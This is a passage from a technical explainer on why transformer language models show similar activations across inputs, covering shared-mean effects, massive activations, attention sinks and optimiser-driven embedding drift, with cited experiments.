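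A simpler remedy is to subtract the shared mean before computing cosines. Independent deviations then have an expected cosine of zero at any text length. Diera and colleagues did this and also matched the lengths of their texts. In their full data, average program length varied sixfold between programming languages, from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. A language's average program length correlated strongly with its similarity to English problem descriptions, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters reduced the sixfold difference to a factor of 1.61.

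### When tokens are correlated

The tokens of a real text aren't independent. In an article about cakes, many deviations will have a component related to baking, and averaging won't cancel it. If two deviations from the same text have an average cosine of r, the average of N deviations has an expected squared length of

D² · (1 + (N − 1) · r) / N

which approaches r · D² for long texts instead of zero. With a mean share of 0.4 and r = 0.1, two 100-token averages on unrelated subjects have an expected cosine of 0.64 instead of 0.95. In effect, the 100 tokens count as only about nine independent ones. Even for arbitrarily long texts the cosine would level off at 0.66.

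In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They made longer texts from sentences in a collection of arXiv abstracts, either by repeating one sentence ten times or by joining it to nine random ones. Both methods reduced the average distance between the resulting vectors, but random mixing reduced it about three times as much. Repeating a sentence adds length but no independent deviations, so we would expect less to cancel out.

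What tokens of the same text have in common can be informative. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation vector into four parts:

x = shared mean + position part + text part + remainder

The position part is the average over texts at a given position, and the text part is the average over one passage's tokens, each minus the shared mean. In GPT-2, the text parts of passages in the same cluster (roughly, the same document or topic) had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages in different clusters. Subtracting the shared mean can therefore reveal topic differences between passage averages that look nearly identical.

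Some models have much more correlation within a text than others. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, looked for pairs of texts whose averages agree but whose token vectors spread out differently around them. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 as

(1 − distance between averages) · (distance between spreads)

Averaging doesn't make texts look alike in every model. In BERT, a sentence about a Virginia Woolf novel and one about a birth on Prince Edward Island scored 0.62. The same pair scored 0.02 in GTE-base, which is BERT trained further to make text averages distinguishable. Over 499,500 pairs from Wikipedia, the mean score was 0.40 for BERT and 0.02 for GTE-base. GTE-base's token vectors lie close together within each text, so averaging them loses little.

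### Frequent tokens

Texts on different subjects also share many of their most common tokens. Consider these two sentences:

"The cake is in the oven, and it will be ready in an hour."

"The case is in the court, and it will be over in a month."

The two sentences share 11 of their 16 tokens, counting punctuation. At the input, each token's vector comes from a lookup table, so the shared tokens contribute equally to both averages and cancel when we subtract one from the other. If the token vectors have independent deviations, the expected squared distance between the averages is 5/16 of what it would be if all 32 tokens were different.

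The cancellation becomes less exact deeper in the network, because a token's vector comes to depend on its context, as the vector for "once" did in BERT. It is unclear how much agreement between two texts the shared tokens still produce there. One could find out by averaging only over the tokens the texts don't share.

In code models, token overlap explains little about which languages have similar activations. Mitra and Kumar found that shared tokens had almost no effect after accounting for length. In Diera and colleagues' data, Java shared the most tokens with English problem descriptions, but its activations were among the least similar to those for English. Python and Ruby were much closer to English despite sharing fewer tokens. These comparisons are between different languages, though, and overlap should matter more between two English texts because they use the same common words.

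Overlap hardly matters for single tokens chosen at random. If no token makes up more than 5% of a text, the chance of picking the same token from both texts is at most 5%.

### The split-half ceiling and the untrained copy

Suppose the average vectors for recipes and for court rulings have a cosine of 0.95. This is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between two samples of recipes. Randomly splitting the recipes into two halves and comparing their averages gives that second cosine, called the split-half ceiling, which is the most similarity that samples of this size could be expected to show.

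With a mean share of 0.4 and independent tokens, the ceiling for averages of 100 tokens would itself be 0.95, so the comparison would have found no difference between recipes and rulings. With 10,000 tokens in each half, the ceiling would be 0.9995, and a cosine of 0.95 would mean that the averages differ by more than sampling noise can explain. Each half should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same recipe share a subject, and having them in both halves would make the ceiling too high.

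Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. If its activation distributions are as similar across inputs as the trained model's, training isn't needed to explain the effect. If they are much less similar, the architecture and the measurement aren't enough to explain it.

Tuomi used both baselines on Phi-2. The split-half cosine of the average normalised vector was 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the layer. The table shows the cosine between the average for prose and the average for other inputs.

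| Input compared with prose | Trained Phi-2 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Other prose | 0.97–0.98 | at least 0.99 |
| Code | 0.76–0.84 | at least 0.99 |
| One token repeated | 0.02–0.05 | 0.51–0.52 |

In the trained model, the similarity for new prose is about at the ceiling. Code is clearly below it, although its cosine of 0.8 might look high on its own. In the untrained copy, prose, code and random tokens all have almost the same average direction.

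The untrained copy also has a larger mean share, rising from 0.54 to 0.78 with depth, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 in the trained model. So a large shared mean isn't by itself evidence that training produced it (a later section covers its causes). In Phi-2, training seems to have made activations less uniform, but this is only one model, and the result for an untrained copy may depend on how its random weights are drawn.

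### Which similarities survive

Normalisation explains equal centres and widths, and pooling can explain similar histograms. Averages of long texts should also have high cosine similarity when their activations share a mean. This probably explains much of the similarity between fantasy, science fiction and sport in GPT-2 XL, where Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over 200 stories per genre.

The direction shared by single tokens is harder to attribute to the way it is measured. Measuring it doesn't involve pooling over coordinates or averaging within a text. RMSNorm, before its gain is applied, rescales a vector without changing its direction, and picking the same token twice is too rare to matter much. The average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in GPT-2's middle layers is therefore a property of the activations themselves, though we can't tell how much of it is due to training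 without an untrained copy of GPT-2. Agreement between averages can also be real if it remains after subtracting the shared mean and exceeds the agreement between unrelated texts of the same length.

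## Do the first token and other special tokens explain it?

In many models, the first token has almost the same activation vector whatever the text, and this vector can be about a hundred times as long as other tokens' vectors. It can make the average activations of two short texts nearly identical. It has much less effect on comparisons between single tokens.

### A fixed start token

Many language models use a special start token at the beginning of every text. The causal mask prevents this token from attending to later ones, so its vector at each layer is the same for every input, apart from rounding errors.

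Any fixed opening has the same effect. Suppose a chat system begins every conversation with the same 50 tokens of template and instructions, and the user asks a 20-token question. The first 50 vectors are identical in every conversation, so 71% of the values in a pooled histogram would be the same whether the question was about cakes or court rulings. Template tokens that come after the question can attend to it, so their vectors can vary.

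### Massive activations

Some models, including Qwen3, have no start token, so their first token is usually an ordinary word. Its vector depends on the word at the input, but hardly at all in the middle layers, because a few of its coordinates there have enormous and nearly fixed values.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They counted an activation as massive if its magnitude was over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. A short sentence has about 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four of them are massive.

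Across 100 text sequences, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507. Their standard deviations were 141 and 83, each about 5.5% of the mean. A value of median size averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The coordinates differ from model to model. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, while in GPT-2 Small the largest value, about 3,000, is in coordinate 447. The affected tokens differ too. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 only the first token has massive activations, but in Mixtral and Phi-2 some delimiters and words like "and" and "of" have them as well. (Outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, are a separate phenomenon.)

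### Why almost any first word will do

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text, in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations in that position, but they rarely did in later ones. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had barely changed from their random initial values.

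The reason is again the causal mask. At later positions, the attention block outputs a mixture of values from many tokens. At the first position there is nothing to mix, so its output reduces to

attention output = W · x̃

where x̃ is the first token's normalised vector and W is a matrix that combines the value and output weights of all the heads. W is the same for every text. In the trained models, this fixed transformation turns almost any first word towards one particular direction, which we can call the trigger direction.

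Something similar happens to full stops and newlines at later positions. In several attention heads in the early layers, these delimiters attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before, so they go through nearly the same fixed transformation as a first token.

GPT-2 works differently because it adds a position vector to each token's starting vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the special treatment of the first token to three components: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's response to the position vector, and the structure of the matrix that computes the keys. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or relocated the effect. But other models lack at least one of these components and still treat the first token specially, so no single mechanism can explain the effect in all architectures.

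### The amplifier

The trigger direction matters because of an early MLP block. In Llama and Qwen models, each hidden unit of this block computes two dot products with the token's vector, applies a function called SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the results. SiLU returns large positive numbers almost unchanged, which is the relevant case here. The unit's output is then a product of two dot products, so it is quadratic in the input. For the few coordinates where massive activations occur, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that one direction dominates the sum over all units:

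output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ · (s · x̃)² = λₖ · n · cos²θ

Here s is the trigger direction, scaled to length one, θ is the angle between s and the token's vector, and λₖ is a constant that depends on the weights. The factor n appears because normalisation gives x̃ a length of √n. (The paper's last line has √n · cos θ instead, but the squares follow from the line before it.)

In a model with n = 4,096 coordinates, n · cos²θ averages 1 for a vector in a random direction, but is about 2,000 for a vector with a cosine of 0.7 to the trigger direction. So a token whose vector points roughly in the trigger direction gets an output thousands of times larger than a typical token's. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

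In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the second of 32 layers, when the MLP adds its output to the residual stream. They stay there until layer 31 because the layers in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates. In layer 31, another MLP adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels them.

Large activations can form without the quadratic MLP. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and recorded the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with the usual MLP, 688 with a purely linear one, and 637 when they replaced all the MLP blocks with attention blocks. The last two designs build up the large values gradually over many layers. Gemma 2 2B, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, also reaches its peak gradually, while in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 a single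 early MLP produces most of the peak.

### What normalisation does to the vector

In the normalised copy that the blocks work from, the massive activations push everything else towards zero. Let C be the set of coordinates with massive activations. Their squares make up almost all of the vector's squared length, so, leaving out the learned gain,

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ ≈ √n · xᵢ / √(Σ xⱼ² over j in C) for i in C, and ≈ 0 for all other i.

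With the average values from LLaMA2-7B, the vector's length is √(2,557² + 1,507²) ≈ 2,968, and √n is 64. One coordinate of the pair becomes 64 · 2,557 / 2,968 ≈ 55.1, and the other becomes about −32.5. An ordinary coordinate of 0.2 becomes about 0.004.

If both massive values were 10% larger, the vector's length would be 10% larger too, and the normalised vector would be the same. The normalised vector therefore depends on the ratio between the massive values, which barely changes from one token to another. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared different tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The tokens' vectors varied in direction before the amplifying block, but the cosine similarities between them were close to 1 after it.

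The residual stream still encodes which word came first, in the other 4,094 coordinates. But those coordinates contribute only about 0.01% of the squared length, so they have almost no effect on cosine similarity.

### Does the text affect the values?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B, where a constant vector can't come from a fixed start token. The inputs were commonsense questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and passages to continue, from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long. The massive activation always appeared at the first token in layer 7. After that layer, the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction for different inputs. In ten models from five families, the corresponding layer was between the second and the seventh.

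Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear, to test whether the model still worked. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average over other texts left it at 68.94%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the massive activations, but not on their small differences between inputs.

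*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them, all run with a start token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
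|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Removing massive activations is disastrous in some models and harmless in others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be harmed. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations.

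The last column is good evidence of constancy only for the first three models. OPT-6.7B predicts equally well with zeros in place of its massive activations, so its good predictions with averages don't show how much the original values vary.

Removing part of the first token's vector can even improve accuracy slightly. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, then zeroed 10% of the first token's coordinates, those with the largest normalisation gains, before each attention block from layer 7 onwards. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. When they zeroed all the coordinates, accuracy fell to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

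### How the values grow in training

The coordinates are fixed in a finished model, but in Pythia-410M they depend on the random seed used for training, so the architecture alone does not determine them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of the model that differ only in that seed. The versions shared none of their three largest coordinates, which were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the standard version, the same three coordinates had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000.

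The first token's vector also became more concentrated between steps 16,000 and 143,000, with the share of its squared length in the top three coordinates rising from 0.55 to 0.99. If those three coordinates keep the same proportions in two texts and the other coordinates are unrelated, the cosine between the texts' first-token vectors is about equal to this share. So the vector may become nearly constant across texts well after its top coordinates have settled.

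The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. In a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size during training was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. With no weight decay, they saw no peak before training ended. This agrees with results from larger models trained by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made the model's predictions slightly worse.

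### Why attention goes to the first token

Tokens with massive activations usually receive a lot of attention too. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). A token that attracts attention without contributing much content is called an attention sink.

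Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" while trying to make models process long streams of text efficiently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Also keeping the first four tokens fixed the problem.

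The most common explanation starts from softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even if no earlier token is relevant. The head can give the unwanted weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this works like a gate. If a₀ is the weight on the first token and its value vector is about zero,

head output ≈ (1 − a₀) · (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

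With a₀ = 0.95, the head's output is only 5% as large as it would be without the sink.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with an explicit gate on each head. When the gate depended on the token's current vector, their measure of sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. When the gate depended only on position, the sinks remained. This is strong evidence for the gating explanation, since the model formed far fewer sinks once it had another way to turn heads down.

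Several other accounts are compatible with this one. By reducing the output of attention heads, a sink may prevent tokens from mixing too much across many layers. It may also help heads concentrate on nearby words, since the measure of sinks fell to between 1.2% and 5.8% in models trained to predict only tokens with at least 2,048 tokens before them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) gives a reason why the sink should be the first token. Later tokens receive averages of several value vectors, which reduces their variance, while the first token receives its own value unaveraged and so stands out.

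Some researchers instead think the model uses the sink to store information about the text for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent arguments that sinks encode global information. This could be true of a delimiter later in the text, but not of a fixed start token under a causal mask, because the start token's vector can't depend on anything that follows it.

A model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step at the end of each block, which cut the largest activation to 520 but left the measure of sinks at 44.7%. In another experiment, a version of GPT-2 used a separate learned vector at each layer in place of the start token's residual stream. Their values stayed between −3 and 3, but the vectors still received substantial attention.

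### What one long vector does to the statistics

Take two 20-token prompts on unrelated subjects. Both have the same first vector, with a length of 3,000, about what we calculated for LLaMA2-7B. Averaging over 20 tokens reduces its contribution to 150. Suppose the other 19 tokens contribute a vector of length 30 to each average, at right angles to the first token's vector and to the corresponding vector from the other prompt. Then the cosine between the two averages is

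150² / (150² + 30²) = 22,500 / 23,400 ≈ 0.96

If we drop the first token from both averages, the cosine is 0. All the similarity came from one token in 20.

The effect weakens in longer texts, because the first token is a smaller part of the average. How quickly depends on whether the other tokens' contribution stays the same or shrinks as independent deviations cancel out:

| Tokens in each text | Cosine if the contribution stays at 30 | Cosine if deviations cancel |
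|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

A shared mean does the opposite, making averages more similar as texts get longer. Comparing averages at several lengths therefore quickly indicates which of the two is responsible.

Massive activations can also make pooled histograms look the same. In a 20-token prompt, LLaMA2-7B has 81,920 values at each layer. The first token's two massive values alone give them a standard deviation of about 10, even though about 99% of the values are no larger than 1.1. If a plotting program divides the range from −1,507 to 2,557 into 100 equal bins, each bin is about 41 wide. Nearly all the other values then fall into one bin, so the histograms of any two texts would look the same.

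If single tokens are instead paired at random from 20-token prompts, only one pair in 400 consists of two first tokens, so such pairs can add at most 0.0025 to the average cosine. A first token and an ordinary one needn't be similar at all. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary tokens were roughly at right angles to the sink tokens in a speech-recognition system built on Llama 3.2.

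Massive activations may explain why Qwen3-8B's variance is concentrated in two directions. If one token in 30 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, that vector contributes 99.7% of the total squared length. Massive activations wouldn't explain the model's high average cosine similarity unless the vectors were averages over whole sentences, including the first token.

### Dropping the tokens

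To test how much of a similarity comes from special tokens, we can leave them out and measure again:

1. Run the model on the complete inputs and save the activation vectors of all tokens at every layer.
2. Compute the pooled histogram, the average vector of each text and the random-pair cosine.
3. Remove the vectors of the first positions, delimiters and template tokens, and compute the same statistics from the rest.
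4. As a control, remove the same number of randomly chosen vectors instead.

If the similarity drops in step 3 but not in step 4, the special tokens were responsible for the difference.

We should remove the vectors after running the model, rather than the tokens beforehand. If we delete the first word of a text, the second word becomes the first token and develops massive activations instead.

The first position also isn't always the right one to drop. McClendon and colleagues found that the location of the sink varied with the training seed, so they looked for the position with the largest activations. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed token at various positions during training. The inserted token became the sink when it was near the beginning of the text, but the first token became the sink when the insertion was at about the 16th position or later. A reasonable precaution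 is therefore to drop the first 16 positions, as Tuomi did in Phi-2, and any later token whose vector is far longer than the median.

Template tokens need checking even if they come late in the input. Anand and colleagues studied a speech system in which fine-tuning had turned markers and instruction words in the middle of the input into additional sinks, with massive activations in the same coordinates as the start token. Rotating one of these tokens' vectors towards that of a nearby ordinary token removed its massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards the start token's produced them.

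In the extreme case of a text that repeats a single token, every position can have the same vector as the first, so dropping the first 16 positions makes no difference. This happens if there is no start token and the model encodes position only in its queries and keys, because attention then takes a weighted average of identical values, which equals any one of them. Having the first token's vector at every position may be why repeated tokens in Phi-2 had an average direction almost at right angles to that of prose.

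The result also depends on the layer. In an ordinary transformer, massive activations are mostly confined to the middle layers, so a test in the first few layers or the last may not detect them. Many newer models combine ordinary attention layers with layers that need less compute and keep a running summary of the text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations in these models peak just before each ordinary attention layer. Between peaks, they fell to about 7% of their peak size in a model with an ordinary attention layer every 12 layers, but only to about 92% with one every three layers. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, so a test at a single layer could easily miss the massive activations.

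Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can represent. Software using float16 records these activations as infinite, so any average that includes them is useless.

### What remains after dropping them

The test removes the special tokens' own vectors from the statistics, but not their effect on other tokens. When later tokens attend to a sink, they all receive a multiple of the same value vector. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that this contribution is nearly identical across tokens and acts like a constant that the attention block adds to each one. So unless the value vector is close to zero, the sink could still add to the shared mean after we exclude its own vector.

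Special tokens can't account for most of the similarity between ordinary tokens, which persists in Phi-2 without the first 16 positions.

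## Where does the shared mean come from?

Ordinary tokens resemble one another even when neither is the first in its text. *All Bark and No Bite* reports an average cosine of 0.62 between pairs of tokens from later positions in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the average is 0.56. Since cosine ≈ s², the mean shares are about 0.79 and 0.75.

The starting vectors could already contain the shared mean, or the layers could add it. The oldest explanation concerns the lookup table that supplies those vectors.

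### Rare words

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German and examined its table of word vectors. Almost every pair of vectors had a positive cosine, so the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, pointed in all directions.

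Their model used the same table at both ends, a practice called weight tying. The table supplied the starting vectors, and in the last step it also scored each possible next word. If h is the final activation vector and eᵢ is the vector of word i, the score is eᵢ · h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. One step of training then changes the vectors in proportion to

(1 − pᵢ) · h for the word that came next, and −pᵢ · h for every other word.

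During training, the vector of the correct word moves towards the hidden state h, and the vectors of all other words move away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so its vector moves away from nearly every h.

For a word that never occurs, Gao and colleagues proved that its best vector can be infinitely long. This happens if some direction has a negative dot product with every h. LayerNorm nearly guarantees that such a direction exists. It outputs gᵢ · zᵢ + bᵢ, where the values zᵢ sum to zero, so taking the dot product with the vector whose coordinates are 1/gᵢ gives

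Σᵢ (1/gᵢ) · (gᵢ · zᵢ + bᵢ) = Σᵢ bᵢ/gᵢ

for every input. Unless this sum happens to be exactly zero, all the final activations are on the same side of the origin. They may be only slightly to one side, however, and the argument needs a bias b, which the RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen doesn't have.

They showed that the best vector for a rare word is close to the one for a word that never occurs. Two rare words are missing from nearly the same texts, so their vectors end up near each other.

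*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by keeping their vectors fixed during training. This reduced the collapse for the whole vocabulary, which is good evidence that the rare tokens' updates drive it. In the same year, Biś and colleagues traced the narrow cone to a shift shared by all the vectors in the table. After the mean was subtracted, the vectors pointed almost evenly in all directions.

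### The optimiser

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) identifies a gap in the rare-word explanation. The probabilities sum to one, so the changes to all the vectors sum to zero. If training simply followed these changes, individual vectors would move but their mean would stay the same.

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this running average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, Adam therefore scales its updates up about ten times as much.

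Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first token comes next. The vectors should move by 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, which sum to zero. If the third token is 100 times rarer than the others, Adam enlarges its step tenfold relative to the other two steps. The sum is then 0.4h − 0.3h − 1.0h = −0.9h, so the mean moves away from h.

To test this, they trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimiser for the embedding table. One used standard Adam and the other Coupled Adam, which applies a single running average to the whole vocabulary. The results table shows the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is nearly the same as the mean share.

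| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Plain gradient descent with momentum also kept the mean small, at 0.02 for the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the drift in the table. The models also predict well without the drift. With 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam lowered the smallest model's test loss from 3.03 to 2.97, and in the two largest runs the losses were almost equal.

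### From the table to the activations

These experiments explain the mean of the table, but they don't by themselves explain the mean of the activations. Adding the same vector c to every eᵢ adds c · h to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The gradient with respect to h is also unchanged. So if a model has separate input and output tables, a shared mean in the output table doesn't affect its predictions or what its layers learn. The mean can reach the activations only through weight tying, which makes it part of every starting vector.

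Five of the tables Shravan measured fit this account. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, which tie their tables, had higher random-pair cosines than Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which keep theirs separate. But the tied models are also far smaller, so the difference could be due to size rather than tying.

Machina and Mercer reached a similar conclusion in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying. But Pythia models are not isotropic in every measurement, since the average cosine between prompts in one of them was around 0.8.

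The rare-word mechanism also depends partly on what we want to explain, a shared direction in the activations. It moves rare tokens' vectors along −h, and if the final activations h pointed evenly in all directions, these steps would mostly cancel over many texts. Gao and colleagues' condition, that some direction has a negative dot product with every h, likewise implies that the mean of h isn't zero. So the mechanism can turn a shared direction in the activations into one in the table, but something else must explain why the activations have one.

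In models like Qwen3, where the layers probably add most of the shared direction, we have to look for the source there.

### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that attention itself favours a shared direction. They began with models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare symbols. All of them had a clear shared direction in at least one layer, so rare tokens can't be the only cause. Models that both read and predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, tended to have higher cosines than those that predict words or pieces of words.

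Language isn't necessary for a shared mean either. Three families of speech transformers had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers also had a shared direction, although the cosines were low in the one called ViT and near zero in MiT. Most convolutional image networks had cosines near zero. Batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean taken over many inputs, may explain this in some of them, but ConvNeXt doesn't use it and also had cosines near zero.

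They then gave random inputs to a single untrained BERT block, adding the same vector to every token. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. If each layer of a deep network does this, the effect can accumulate. That would fit the untrained copy of Phi-2, where the mean share rose with depth.

The shared mean probably comes from averaging in attention. An attention block outputs weighted averages of value vectors, which preserve any mean the vectors share while deviations from it partly cancel. In an untrained block, the weights are close to equal. With equal weights over 512 tokens and independent deviations, averaging would shrink the deviations to about 4% of their original length.

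Trained attention concentrates on fewer tokens, so averaging in attention should have a weaker effect. In trained GPT-2, Jorgensen and colleagues found that the attention blocks' outputs had lower average cosines than the residual stream, which suggests that this averaging isn't the main source of the shared mean in that model.

Godey and colleagues propose another reason why training might favour a shared direction. In successive checkpoints of BERT models, they found that the average query and average key of most heads came to point in the same or opposite directions. The dot product of these averages grew in magnitude, and attention became more concentrated. They suggest that this drift in the averages helps attention concentrate on specific tokens.

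The algebra supports only part of this. Write a query as q̄ + a and the key at position j as k̄ + cⱼ, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. The score is

q̄ · k̄ + a · k̄ + q̄ · cⱼ + a · cⱼ

The first two terms are the same at every position, so softmax cancels them, and growth in q̄ · k̄ can't concentrate attention. A large average query can concentrate attention through q̄ · cⱼ, which gives a head a fixed preference for certain tokens whatever the current token is. This doesn't require the average key to align with the average query. The paper describes its evidence as correlational.

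Changing the attention pattern changes the cosines. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* removed the causal mask from Sheared-Llama-1.3B, letting tokens attend to later positions. The average cosine rose at every layer, though the authors had expected it to fall. The rise could be because attention was averaging over more positions.

A model can have a shared direction without attention. Mamba has no attention, and its final states are nearly identical across inputs. Wagh and Singh suspect that its weights push every update in roughly the same direction. If so, this is also a form of averaging, because the slowly decaying state accumulates the common part of the updates while the rest partly cancels.

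### How the mean grows during training

In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of the shared mean. They trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 100 billion tokens and measured its activations during training.

They put the activation vectors of l tokens into the rows of a matrix X and called their average μ. Subtracting the mean is the same as subtracting a matrix in which every row is μ. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The paper measures the strength of the mean by

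R = ‖μ‖ / √(average of ‖x‖²)

which is the mean share.

To compare the mean with other patterns in the data, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns in order of strength:

X = Σₖ σₖ · uₖ · vₖᵀ

Here vₖ is a direction, uₖ lists how much of that direction each token has, and σₖ is the strength of the pattern. Averaging the rows gives

μ = (1/√l) · Σₖ σₖ · βₖ · vₖ

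where βₖ is the sum of the entries of uₖ divided by √l. If all tokens have about the same amount of a pattern, βₖ is close to 1 or −1. If positive and negative amounts cancel, it is close to 0. So the mean points along v₁ when the strongest pattern is also one that all tokens share.

This was the case late in training. After 170,000 steps, the cosine between μ and v₁ was close to 0.99 at the input to the last layer's MLP block. Almost every token had a positive cosine with μ, while cosines with v₂ had mixed signs. Massive activations in a few first tokens could produce a strong top pattern, but they wouldn't give nearly all the other tokens a positive component along it.

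The value of 0.99 isn't independent evidence, because a large mean tends to produce it. If R is 0.7, about half of the total squared length lies along μ, so the strongest pattern must point in nearly the same direction as μ unless the deviations are also concentrated in one direction.

R generally increased during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers, while the mean stayed closely aligned with v₁. At an early checkpoint, both the attention and MLP blocks increased R. Later, most of the increase came from the MLP blocks, while attention did more to change the mean's direction. Attention alone is therefore unlikely to produce the shared mean in this model.

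The growth seems to conflict with the Phi-2 result, where the trained model has a smaller mean share than its untrained copy. Both could be true of the same model if the mean share fell at the start of training and rose later. The earliest checkpoint Cao and colleagues illustrate is at step 10,000, so it wouldn't show an initial fall.

### The largest values

Cao and colleagues also found that the source of the largest activation values changes. They took the largest 0.1% of values and computed, for each one,

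(mean of that coordinate)² / (value)²

Early in training, this ratio was mostly small, so these values came mainly from deviations from the mean. Late in training, the median ratio in deep layers was about 0.95. The square root of 0.95 is about 0.97, so for a typical large value, the coordinate's mean was about 97% of the value.

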